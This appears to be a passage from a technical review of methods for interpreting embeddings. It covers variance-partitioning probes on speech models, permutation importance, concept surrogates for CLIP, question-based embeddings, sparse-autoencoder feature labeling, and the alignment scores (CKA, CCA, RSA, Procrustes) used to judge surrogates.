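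The ordering might reverse for embeddings of whole utterances. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged the vectors over each utterance before applying principal component analysis. The component with the most variance encoded pitch and related characteristics such as gender. This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' result because averaging removes much of the variation due to phones, which change many times within an utterance, but keeps the variation due to the speaker, who stays the same.

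Shen and colleagues tuned a version of wav2vec2 to identify speakers. In layers 9 to 12 of this model, the five feature sets together explained most of the variance. Without speaker identity, the unexplained variance was close to 1, while removing acoustics or phonetics made almost no difference. Yet a decoding probe could predict phones from the top layers with accuracy well above the baseline. Like pitch in the three-dimensional example, phones are still present in these layers but account for very little of the variance.

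Shen and colleagues tuned this model on the same 100 hours of audiobooks that they used for the probe, so it had already learned to recognise these speakers. Another speaker-identification model, tuned on a different collection of voices, gave results much like the base model's in the same test. They suggest that the unfamiliar data or a different tuning process could explain this. The near-total dominance of speaker identity may therefore not extend to voices outside the model's tuning data.

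### Unique and shared variance

Removing a set and refitting measures only what the set adds to the others. This can be misleading when features are correlated. Let $a$ be temperature and $b$ dew point, each with variance one, and let their correlation be 0.9. Suppose a dimension of a climate embedding is

$$z = a + b + e,$$

where $e$ is unrelated noise with variance 0.95. The variance of $a + b$ is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so $z$ has a variance of 4.75, and the two features together predict it with an R² of 3.8/4.75 = 0.80. The covariance of $z$ with temperature is 1.9, so temperature alone gives 1.9²/4.75 = 0.76. Dew point alone gives the same.

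Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, use the standard formulas for splitting up such scores:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}(A)} = R^2_{A,B} - R^2_B, \qquad R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B}.$$

Each feature's unique variance is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, and the shared variance is 0.72. Someone who removed one feature at a time would report that temperature and dew point contribute 4% each, and might drop both, losing the whole 80%. Testing each feature alone would give 76% for each, which adds up to more than 100%.

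Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, simulated an extreme case with three groups of ten features, where the second group was almost a copy of the first. The quantity to predict depended twice as strongly on the signal behind these two groups as on the signal behind the third. Using either of the first two groups alone reduced the squared error by 3.93. But leaving either one out and refitting changed the error by about 0, because the other contained almost the same information. Leaving out the third group raised the error by 1.01, so it looked like the only important one.

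Shared variance is negative when two features together explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone. For example, another dimension, $z = a - b$ with no noise, measures how dry the air is. Temperature and dew point each predict it with an R² of 0.05 alone, but together they predict it perfectly. The unique variances are then 0.95 each and the shared variance is −0.90.

Reporting all the unique and shared parts quickly becomes impractical as the number of feature sets grows. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, note that $m$ feature sets give $2^m - 1$ parts. Shen and colleagues' five sets would give 31, but they instead removed sets one at a time and in selected pairs.

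They also checked how far the sets overlap by predicting the speaker from the other features. A linear classifier was right 6.1% of the time with acoustics and 0.8% with phonetics, against about 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker. They conclude that short stretches of sound reveal almost nothing about who is speaking. But the sets could still overlap heavily in what they explain. If there were 250 speakers, half of them men, a classifier using an acoustic feature that revealed only the speaker's gender would identify the right person 0.8% of the time, yet all the variance that feature explained would be shared with speaker identity. Predicting the acoustic features from the speaker would be the more relevant check.

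Similarly, a decoding probe might find grammar in a model that only encodes words, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. When Shen and colleagues removed the syntax set from the regression but kept the lexicon set, the unexplained variance rose in BERT and in both versions of wav2vec2 they tested. Removing the lexicon set raised it more.

So the syntax set explains some unique variance, although some of this may not reflect grammar. The set includes each word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, which fastText embeddings of single words hardly predict (R² of about 0.01). BERT receives each word piece's position in its input, so some of the syntax set's contribution could come from position alone. Testing position separately from part of speech would settle this.

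To measure shared variance, Shimizu and colleagues predicted brain responses from the embeddings of three speech models and from readable features such as phones, grammar and answers to yes/no questions about a word's meaning. The data came from nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes who listened to a 30-minute podcast excerpt. The readable features also explained most of the brain variance that the embeddings explained. This suggests that familiar features account for most of the match between these models and the brain, but it doesn't show how much of the variance in the embeddings themselves those features explain.

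Shimizu and colleagues used banded ridge regression, which gives each feature set its own penalty. Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain that the best penalty depends on a set's size, its internal correlations and how well it predicts, so a single penalty rarely suits every set. Shen and colleagues used a single penalty, but this probably matters much less with their roughly 184,000 training frames than it would with the 7,200 time points in the brain study.

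### Shuffling features in groups

Refitting takes time, so many researchers instead shuffle a feature's values among the inputs and measure how much worse the already fitted model does. When features are correlated, shuffling creates inputs that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy and would have to make predictions for pregnant men. In their simulations, random forests and neural networks ranked two features with a correlation of 0.9 above three others that had the same true effect, while linear models kept the correct order.

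Shuffling can therefore overstate a group's importance where refitting understates it. In Au and colleagues' simulation, shuffling either of the twin groups raised the error by about 2.6, compared with about 0 for removing the group and refitting. The increase was larger with shuffling because the fitted model relied on both groups and was not refitted afterward.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predict a feature from all the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, after a transformation that keeps the results within the feature's observed range. This mostly avoids impossible inputs, but it again measures only a feature's unique information, so temperature and dew point would both look unimportant.

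Grouped permutation shuffles a set of related features together, so that each input receives all of another input's values for that set. This preserves the relationships within the group and prevents any feature in it from substituting for another. Whealing, Gaizauskas and Hain (2026) used this method for speech in *Asymmetric Correspondence Learning for Lexical and Style Embeddings*. They explain that shuffling features one at a time could produce a recording whose pitch is both high and low.

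Their system learns one embedding for the word and another for the speaking style. For example, the word encoder might receive Ann saying "river" and the style encoder Ben saying "stone". A decoder then combines the two embeddings to reconstruct another speech model's representation of Ben saying "river". Linear decoding probes suggest that the separation worked. They identified the speaker from the style embedding 97.9% of the time and the word 0.17% of the time.

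Whealing and colleagues argue that the style embedding still retains a lot of information about words. They divide the variance between words by the variance within words and get 0.86, compared with 1.01 for speakers. Word identity therefore accounts for 0.86/1.86, or 46%, of the variance. That share equals the R² of an encoding probe with one column per word, scored on its own training data.

Such a score is easily inflated, because the test set has only 3,380 recordings of 2,645 different words. Grouping recordings into random pairs would already give about 50%. Better evidence comes from a score where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Clusters in the style embedding score 0.24 against word labels and 0.44 against speaker labels. The embedding probably retains some information about words, but the amount is unclear.

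Whealing and colleagues sorted each of the two embeddings into clusters and trained a random forest to predict a recording's cluster from 88 acoustic features. They then shuffled the features in 11 groups, such as pitch, loudness and rhythm, to measure how much each group mattered to the predictions. Pitch mattered most for the style clusters but hardly mattered for the word clusters. The most important groups for the word clusters described the shape of the sound spectrum, which depends largely on the vocal tract.

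This contrast comes partly from the design. According to the paper's conclusion, the acoustic features came from the recording to be reconstructed, which is Ben saying "river" in the example. The word encoder had only Ann's voice as input, so Ben's pitch could hardly predict its clusters. The style encoder's input was Ben saying "stone", so sounds specific to "river" couldn't help much in predicting its clusters either. The forest also predicts cluster labels instead of embeddings, so it ignores variation within a cluster. As the paper acknowledges, correlations between groups remain a problem, for instance between the resonances of the vocal tract, which are in three separate groups.

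### Set size, linear maps and interventions

Comparisons between feature sets also depend on how many columns each set has. Shen and colleagues reduced the lexicon set from 100 columns to 25, the size of the acoustic set, by keeping its first 25 principal components. The lexicon set's contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of the original, and to about 29% with 10 components. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features within one model. The results hardly changed when they shuffled a set instead of removing it, which keeps the number of regression inputs the same, so that number was not itself the problem.

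A linear encoding probe can also miss features that act in combination. Suppose a dimension is 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is true, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is true half the time, neither correlates with the dimension, and a linear regression on both gives an R² of zero. Adding a column for each combination of the two raises the R² to 1. Lampinen and colleagues added such columns for their hard feature, one for every pattern of the four inputs, but the easy feature still explained much more of the variance when the network had learned both together. Shen and colleagues use so many features that a column for every combination would be unmanageable, and they acknowledge that ridge regression may miss nonlinear relationships.

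Shen and colleagues also stress that their probe is observational. The features and the model's vectors come from the same recordings, so a regression can't show whether the model computes a feature or something that usually accompanies it. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues intervened instead. They changed individual principal components of speech vectors and synthesised speech from the result, and the corresponding characteristics of the voice changed. This is direct evidence that those components control the characteristics in synthesised speech, though other downstream models may not use them in the same way.

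## Surrogates built from named concepts, questions and learned features

An encoding probe needs a table of features, such as the elevation of every place or the pitch of every sound. Nobody has such a table for the photographs on the web or the passages in a search engine's index, so researchers generate the features. They can start from a long list of phrases, put questions to a language model, or learn directions from the embeddings and name them afterwards. These methods can describe far more than land cover and elevation, but a model supplies the features' values, their names or both, so researchers need to check the names as well as the fit.

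### A vocabulary of 15,000 phrases

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors, so a phrase such as "birthday party" has a vector that people can compare with those of photographs. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes each image vector as a weighted sum of phrase vectors.

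They built the vocabulary from the captions in LAION-400m, the dataset that most versions of CLIP train on. They dropped any phrase whose vector nearly duplicated another (cosine similarity above 0.9) and any two-word phrase whose vector nearly matched the average of its two words' vectors. From the rest, they kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases.

Images and text occupy different parts of CLIP's space. Cosine similarity averages about 0.3 between two images or between two captions, but about zero between an image and a caption. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average phrase vector from each phrase vector, then rescale every vector to length one.

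Let $z$ be the centred image vector and $C$ a table with one phrase vector per column. For each image, they choose weights $w$, none of them negative, that minimise

$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j.$$

This is a lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. With $\lambda$ at about 0.2 to 0.3, between 5 and 20 phrases per image keep a positive weight. The weights can't be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Even antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 pairs, their average cosine after centring was 0.14, whereas exactly opposite directions would give −1.

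At the minimum, every phrase $c_j$ with a positive weight satisfies

$$c_j^\top (z - Cw) = \lambda,$$

and for every other phrase the left-hand side is at most $\lambda$. Since $z - Cw$ is the remainder, a phrase gets a weight only if it resembles the part of the image vector that the other phrases haven't covered.

In an invented example, a photograph of a dog on a beach has a cosine of 0.45 with "beach", 0.35 with "sand" and 0.30 with "dog". "Beach" and "sand" have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, "dog" is at right angles to both, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The solution gives "beach" a weight of 0.20 and "dog" 0.05. "Sand" gets zero weight because its dot product with the remainder is 0.35 − 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.23, which is below the threshold of 0.25. The explanation includes "dog" and omits "sand", even though the image is more similar to "sand", so a missing phrase is poor evidence that the embedding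 lacks the concept.

SpLiCE also differs from an encoding probe in where the feature values come from. Van der Plas and colleagues took land cover from a map and predicted the embedding from it. For SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues compute the phrase weights from the embedding itself, so a close reconstruction doesn't show that the phrases describe the picture, and someone has to check them against it.

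### Poor reconstruction, good classification

CLIP can classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a camel" for each class, and the image gets the label of the class whose vector is closest to its own. Bhalla and colleagues repeated this classification with SpLiCE's reconstructions in place of the image vectors. As a baseline, they replaced SpLiCE's phrases with 15,000 random directions.

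The phrases often did no better than the random directions in cosine similarity to the original vectors. In zero-shot classification, they did far better than the random directions and came close to CLIP itself. With 20 to 35 phrases per image, accuracy on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, was 0.66, compared with 0.67 for the original vectors. The loss was larger on VOC 2007, a dataset of everyday objects, where accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.83.

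Random directions are a surprisingly strong baseline because a large dictionary of them can reconstruct a vector moderately well, even though the directions have no meaning. CLIP's vectors here have 512 dimensions, and the closest of 15,000 random directions to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with it. That direction accounts for 0.17², or about 3%, of the vector's squared length. Picking 20 directions one after another leaves roughly 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of the squared length unexplained, so the reconstruction has a cosine of about 0.67 with the original vector.

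Bhalla and colleagues believe that the phrases capture only the meaning CLIP encodes, and not non-semantic "noise" such as camera orientation, lighting and the choice between synonyms. But the vocabulary can name at least some of this supposedly non-semantic content, since their own results include the phrases "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which they take as signs that CLIP encodes perspective and lighting.

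The contrast could also come from the test, because a zero-shot classifier uses only the dot products between the image vector and the class names' vectors. The same text encoder embeds the class names and the vocabulary phrases, and many class names are probably in the vocabulary. A surrogate could preserve those dot products and lose much of the other information in the image vector, including some that people would consider meaningful.

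ImageNet provides some evidence for this. Many of its classes are animals that are hard to describe in two words, such as the red-breasted merganser, a duck, and accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. The original vocabulary had therefore missed meaningful information about species, not just noise. Directions learned from images also did slightly better than phrases at finding the right image for a caption once each description had more than 30 entries, which suggests that the image vectors hold caption-relevant information that the phrases miss.

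Another possibility is that CLIP doesn't simply add concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated the canvas's vector with a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. Both weights were near 0.5, which they regard as preliminary evidence that CLIP is linear. But the cosine between the sum and the canvas's vector was only about 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. Shrinking the pictures may account for some of that.

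A decoding probe on the remainder could help distinguish between these explanations. If the probe could predict, say, the number of people in a photograph or the breed of a dog, the remainder would not be noise. The paper doesn't report such a probe.

### Editing and checking the concepts

Bhalla and colleagues edited the weights to test whether they control what their names suggest. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

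This is good evidence that the two names fit. If half the faces in the test wore glasses, guessing would score 0.50, so other phrases would still carry some of the information. Dufter and Schütze saw a similar result when they deleted a gender axis from word embeddings. The edit also changes only the surrogate. A classifier that receives CLIP's original vectors might detect glasses through other directions.

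Several checks against the pictures were encouraging. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman" in CIFAR100, a set of small labelled images. The researchers then found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In a collection of car photographs, the weights on "yellow" and "convertible" roughly followed the actual shares of yellow cars and convertibles from year to year. But "doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's kimono class, and it was wrong as a description of the photographs, which all showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or its training captions.

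### Fitting similarities between images

EXPLAIN-R, presented at NeurIPS 2025, also describes an image as a linear combination of concepts. According to *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model*, it is trained to match CLIP's similarity between pairs of images. This avoids the problem of arbitrary axes.

However, a method like this may miss directions with little variance. Suppose it minimises the squared error in dot products. For two independent inputs from the invented embedding with variances 80, 15 and 5, the dot product has a mean square of 80² + 15² + 5² = 6,650. Leaving out $z_3$ loses 25 of this, or 0.4%, even though $z_3$ has 5% of the variance. A surrogate can therefore match the similarities almost perfectly without $z_3$, the dimension that held pitch in the earlier example.

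The EXPLAIN-R paper reports better faithfulness than a baseline, and participants in its user study found the explanations more relevant, complete and useful. Their completeness ratings mostly reflect how well the listed concepts cover the photograph, because people can't see what else the vector contains.

Any fixed vocabulary leaves out some concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts visual concepts from the image encoder, then uses a multimodal language model to name and filter them. Finally, it keeps a set of concepts that reconstructs CLIP's vectors well. This method can find concepts that nobody thought to list, but someone then has to verify their names.

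### Answers to yes/no questions

Features of text are easy to state as questions. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced QA-Emb, an embedding in which each entry is a language model's answer to a question such as "Does the input mention time?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

They tested it on fMRI brain scans of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts. Some prompts asked it to use its knowledge of neuroscience or to list properties of sentences in stories, and others asked it to summarise examples from the data. Two smaller language models answered the questions for ten-word stretches of the stories, and a ridge regression predicted the brain responses from the answers. To shorten the list of questions, Benara and colleagues used an elastic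 net, a relative of the lasso that drops features that add little.

For one listener, 29 questions gave a mean correlation of 0.122 between predicted and measured responses. Eng1000, an older set of 985 readable features based on which words occur together, reached 0.118. Across all three listeners, QA-Emb averaged 0.116, about 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best of several LLaMA language models. The paper reports an average improvement of 26% over Eng1000, but the averages in one of its tables are 0.114 and 0.097, an improvement of about 18%.

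These correlations are low partly because they are averages over about 100,000 small regions of the brain, many of which probably have little to do with language. They make it hard to conclude that QA-Emb and BERT contain the same information, because a correlation of 0.116 corresponds to about 1.3% of the variance, and the two embeddings could be predicting different parts of it. Splitting the score into unique and shared variance, as Shimizu and colleagues did for speech models, would show how much the predictions overlap. Measuring how much of BERT's embedding the 674 answers recover would require an encoding probe, which the brain study doesn't include.

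The maps of regression weights are better evidence that particular questions measure what they appear to measure. The question about descriptions of a physical setting had high weights in brain regions that neuroscientists already associate with places, and the pattern was similar in the two listeners whose responses the model predicted best.

The individual answers need a separate check, because errors in them barely affect the brain test score. To save computing time, Benara and colleagues trained one small model to give all 674 answers at once. Its answers matched the original ones only 88.5% of the time, but the mean correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Errors that average out in this score can still make the explanation of a single text wrong.

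### Learning directions and naming them

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, so it needs no list of concepts or questions. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on OpenAI's embeddings of scientific abstracts, 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from computer science. For an embedding $x$, the network computes

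$$h = \operatorname{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d h + b_d,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a learned direction, and $h$ holds the strength of each one. If $k$ is 2 and the entries start as (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2), the reconstruction is 0.9 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the third, plus the constant $b_d$. In one of their main versions, 1,536 numbers become 9,216 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

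Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. An extra term trains features that have stopped activating to reconstruct the error left by the others, which brings them back into use. The objective doesn't refer to meaning, but the hope is that an abstract involves only a few of the many possible subjects, so a sparse description will tend to find them.

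Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, note that many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same vectors equally well. Small changes in the training settings can produce a very different set with a similar error. They propose checking whether combining a few learned features reproduces concepts that people have defined independently. Passing this check makes a set more plausible, but gives little information about the features that match no known concept.

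In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from SimLM, a model for matching search queries with passages. They used about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a public search dataset. With about 32 active features per passage, the autoencoders reproduced 81% of the variation in the embeddings.

GPT-4.1 mini labeled each feature from the 30 passages that activated the feature most strongly, following a prompt that asked for at most eight words. One label was "Pregnancy milestones and fetal development anxieties". As with the film dimensions, a label based on the most extreme examples may not fit the rest.

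### Matching passages to their labels

Park and colleagues then tested whether the labels identify a passage. Six graduate students saw the labels and strengths for one passage at a time and had to pick that passage out from among nine others chosen at random. Over 600 passages they were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The labels clearly carry information about the passages, but the task is easy. One passage, about prices and incomes in the 1960s, has "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" as its top label, with a strength of 5.80. The second label has only 1.62. Before showing the strengths, Park and colleagues multiplied each one by

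$$\log\frac{\text{number of passages}}{1 + \text{number that activate the feature}},$$

which favours rare features. The top feature's strength was 0.90 before this step, which implies that it is active for about one passage in 600. The chance that any of nine random passages also activates it is about 1.5%. If that label is accurate, the other labels hardly matter.

The weighting also hides much of the embedding. It reduced the strongest feature listed for this passage, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", from 4.94 to 0.00. A feature with a weight near zero must be active for nearly every passage, so it is useless for telling them apart. It may still vary in strength, and it accounts for part of what the autoencoder reconstructs. The matching test therefore shows that the labels pick out what is distinctive about a passage, but not that they describe most of the embedding or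 that every label is correct.

Distractors on similar subjects, such as nine other passages about the cost of living, would make the test harder. A comparison with simple keywords would also help, since six unusual words from each passage might do just as well.

In another test, the students predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query. They saw the passages as well as the labels, so they could often have guessed from the text. The most informative pairs contained a correct passage that SimLM had missed and another that it had ranked in its top 1,000. Someone who judged by relevance alone would tend to choose the correct passage, which SimLM had ranked lower. The students were right 92.1% of the time, which suggests that the labels gave them some information about the model's behaviour.

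### Scoring labels automatically

An autoencoder can have thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models do the scoring. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes several methods.

| Method | What the judge receives | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A label and a text | Predicts how strongly the feature responds to a particular word |
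| Detection | A label and a text | Decides whether the text activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | A label and a text with a word highlighted | Decides whether that word activates the feature |
| Intruder detection | Several texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, with no label | Finds the odd one out |

O'Neill and colleagues used a form of detection. One language model wrote each label, and another rated its confidence that the feature would be active for each of six new abstracts, three of which did activate it. The median correlation between this confidence and whether the feature was active ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and from 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics. It was higher for autoencoders with fewer features, perhaps because these learn broader subjects that are easier to name.

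Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive texts can make it look more precise than it is. Suppose a feature is active for one text in 1,000, and a judge using its label is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text. Out of 100,000 texts, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 active ones, but also 4,995 inactive ones. About 98% of the texts the judge picked wouldn't activate the feature. A label that is too broad, such as "galaxies" for a feature about dwarf galaxies, can easily get a high detection score on a balanced test.

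Intruder detection tests a feature without using its label. Paulo and Belrose showed people four texts that activate a feature to a similar degree and one, the intruder, that doesn't. Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% with the strongest activations, which is a reason to be careful with labels based only on the strongest examples.

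Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with human accuracy. This supports using language models as judges, though the people were the paper's authors, who may be unusually good at spotting such patterns. On a smaller set of features, the model's correlation was 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with the other. The features came from the inner layers of a small language model, where they respond to individual words, so agreement might differ for embeddings that summarise a whole passage.

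Park and colleagues ran a similar test with nine activating passages and one intruder. GPT-4.1 mini found the intruder 86% of the time for the learned features and 46% of the time for SimLM's original dimensions. This fits the earlier argument about arbitrary axes, since SimLM compares vectors by their cosine. But 46% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. If you take the nine most extreme of 8.8 million passages along almost any direction, they are probably somewhat alike. Rocchi and colleagues warn that random directions may get automatic scores similar to those of learned ones.

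Coherent examples alone therefore don't show that a direction is special. In 2026, *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* introduced a hypothesis test for axis-dependent structure. Its premise is that current concept methods aren't statistically rigorous enough to validate the concepts they find.

### Features that a document leaves implicit

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, try to recover features that an ordinary sparse autoencoder misses, such as what a document could be used for. For 11,796 documents, they had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose, and a set of questions and answers, and they embedded these texts. They then trained three small networks to predict these embeddings from the document's own embedding. Each document has four vectors, the original and three predictions. The explanation for a match between a query and a document lists the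 features that are active for the query and for at least one of the document's four vectors.

In one example, the query is about Marx's account of profit and the document is about surplus value. The features the ordinary autoencoder finds in both are vague, such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval lists "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution", which are much more useful to a reader.

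However, the last two of these features are inactive in the document's original vector, and the search engine's score depends only on that vector. The networks compute their predictions from the same vector, so it must contain some basis for them. But a network could also fill in what documents on similar subjects usually discuss. An explanation may then describe the document well and still be wrong about why it ranked highly.

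To test whether the shared features were connected to the score, Cai and colleagues removed those features' directions from the original document vector. The vector's similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, and it fell more than when they used the ordinary autoencoder's features. Some drop is expected whatever the features' labels, because a feature that is active for the query will usually point partly in the query's direction.

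The comparison also favours Xetrieval because, to equalise the number of features, Cai and colleagues kept only the features from Xetrieval's list that the query and document shared most strongly, but used the ordinary autoencoder's whole list. Taking the strongest few from both would be fairer. Xetrieval's labels also got higher detection scores, but the same language model, Qwen3-32B, both wrote and judged the labels, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

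*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of medical queries and documents. It adds a term to the reconstruction error that uses labelled matches between queries and documents to improve retrieval from the sparse features. This should make the features more useful for explaining medical searches, but a feature may partly reflect what the autoencoder learned from the matches, as well as what was prominent in the original embedding.

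## What the recovery and alignment scores measure

Most studies summarize a surrogate with one number. Some report recovery, while others report alignment scores, which measure how similar two sets of vectors are even if their dimensions don't correspond. The choice of score matters because the same surrogate can get 0.33 on one and 0.98 on another.

Let $Z$ be a table with one row per input and one column per dimension of the embedding, and let $S$ be the surrogate's table for the same inputs. Every column has mean zero. The Frobenius norm $\lVert Z\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so $\lVert Z\rVert_F^2$ is the embedding's total variation.

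### Two ways to average R²

Recovery is the variance-weighted R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert Z - S\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z\rVert_F^2}.$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for any two sets of vectors, in which a linear regression first predicts one set from the other. This score does not depend on how the errors are spread across dimensions, so missing one small dimension completely can lower it as much as adding a little noise to all of them.

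The alternative is to compute R² for each of the $d$ dimensions and take the plain average:

$$\bar R^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} R_j^2.$$

The average R² across dimensions ignores variance, so a dimension with 5% of the variation counts as much as one with 80%. For the invented embedding with variances 80, 15 and 5, a surrogate that reproduces only $z_1$ has a variance-weighted R² of 0.80 but an average R² of (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33.

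The plain average also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the model had output $z_1$ and $z_3$ rotated by 45 degrees. Each new dimension would have a variance of 42.5, and the same surrogate would explain 40 of it, for an R² of 0.94. The average would rise to 0.63, while the variance-weighted score would stay at 0.80. Since the axes of many embeddings are arbitrary, the plain average is hard to interpret unless the individual dimensions matter for some other reason.

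### Scores for spaces with different axes

Both kinds of R² require a surrogate with one column for each dimension of the embedding. Alignment scores can also compare tables with different numbers of columns, such as one with 64 satellite dimensions and one with ten land-cover features.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in each table whose values correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the narrower table has $p$ dimensions and the correlations are $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p$, a common summary is

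$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2.$$

CCA ignores how much variance each direction has. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) explains that it detects what linear decoders can read from both spaces, even if their geometries differ. CCA is also unreliable on small samples. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score that, like CCA, is unchanged by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for all embeddings once they have as many independent dimensions as there are inputs.

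Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each space and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}\big(d(s_i, s_k),\ d(z_i, z_k)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<k.$$

The correlation is usually a rank correlation. If the pairwise distances between three recordings are 2, 5 and 6 in the embedding and 1, 9 and 10 in the surrogate, with the pairs in the same order, RSA is 1. The score therefore doesn't depend on the axes, the overall scale or any stretching that keeps the distances in order.

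Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert S^\top Z\rVert_F^2}{\lVert S^\top S\rVert_F\,\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F}.$$

The entries of $S^\top Z$ are the covariances between the surrogate's columns and the embedding's, up to a constant factor that cancels. Rotation and overall scaling don't change CKA, but unlike CCA, it gives more weight to directions with more variance. Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that networks trained from different random starting points tend to have similar large principal components.

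Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects one table to bring it as close as possible to the other, adding columns of zeros if the widths differ:

$$P = \min_{Q}\lVert Z - SQ\rVert_F.$$

Here $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. Normalized Bures similarity turns the best match into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{NBS} = \frac{\lVert S^\top Z\rVert_*}{\lVert S\rVert_F\,\lVert Z\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Some papers convert this to an angle and report an angular Procrustes score, $1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$. Both scores ignore rotation and overall scale.

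### Scoring the 80/15/5 example

For the surrogate that reproduces only $z_1$, the covariance table has one non-zero entry, 80. The embedding's squared variances sum to 6,650, as before, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{80^2}{80\sqrt{6650}} \approx 0.98, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} = \frac{80}{\sqrt{80}\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.89.$$

CKA is higher than Bures similarity here because it sums squared covariances. When a surrogate copies a principal component exactly, the covariance between them equals the component's variance, so CKA counts the square of that variance. $z_1$ has 80% of the variance but 6,400/6,650, or 96%, of the squared variance. Bures similarity is the square root of the 80% share, and CKA is the square root of the 96% share.

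The table adds two other surrogates. For RSA, it uses an ordinary correlation between squared distances and assumes normally distributed dimensions, which makes RSA equal to CKA.

| Score | Only $z_1$ | $z_1$ and $z_2$ | Only $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-weighted R² | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average R² | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| CCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| CKA | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
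| Normalized Bures | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

In the middle column, CKA is 0.998 before rounding, even though the surrogate has lost $z_3$ entirely. All three surrogates get the maximum CCA score because CCA divides by the number of dimensions in the narrower table. Dividing by the embedding's three dimensions would give the same values as the average R².

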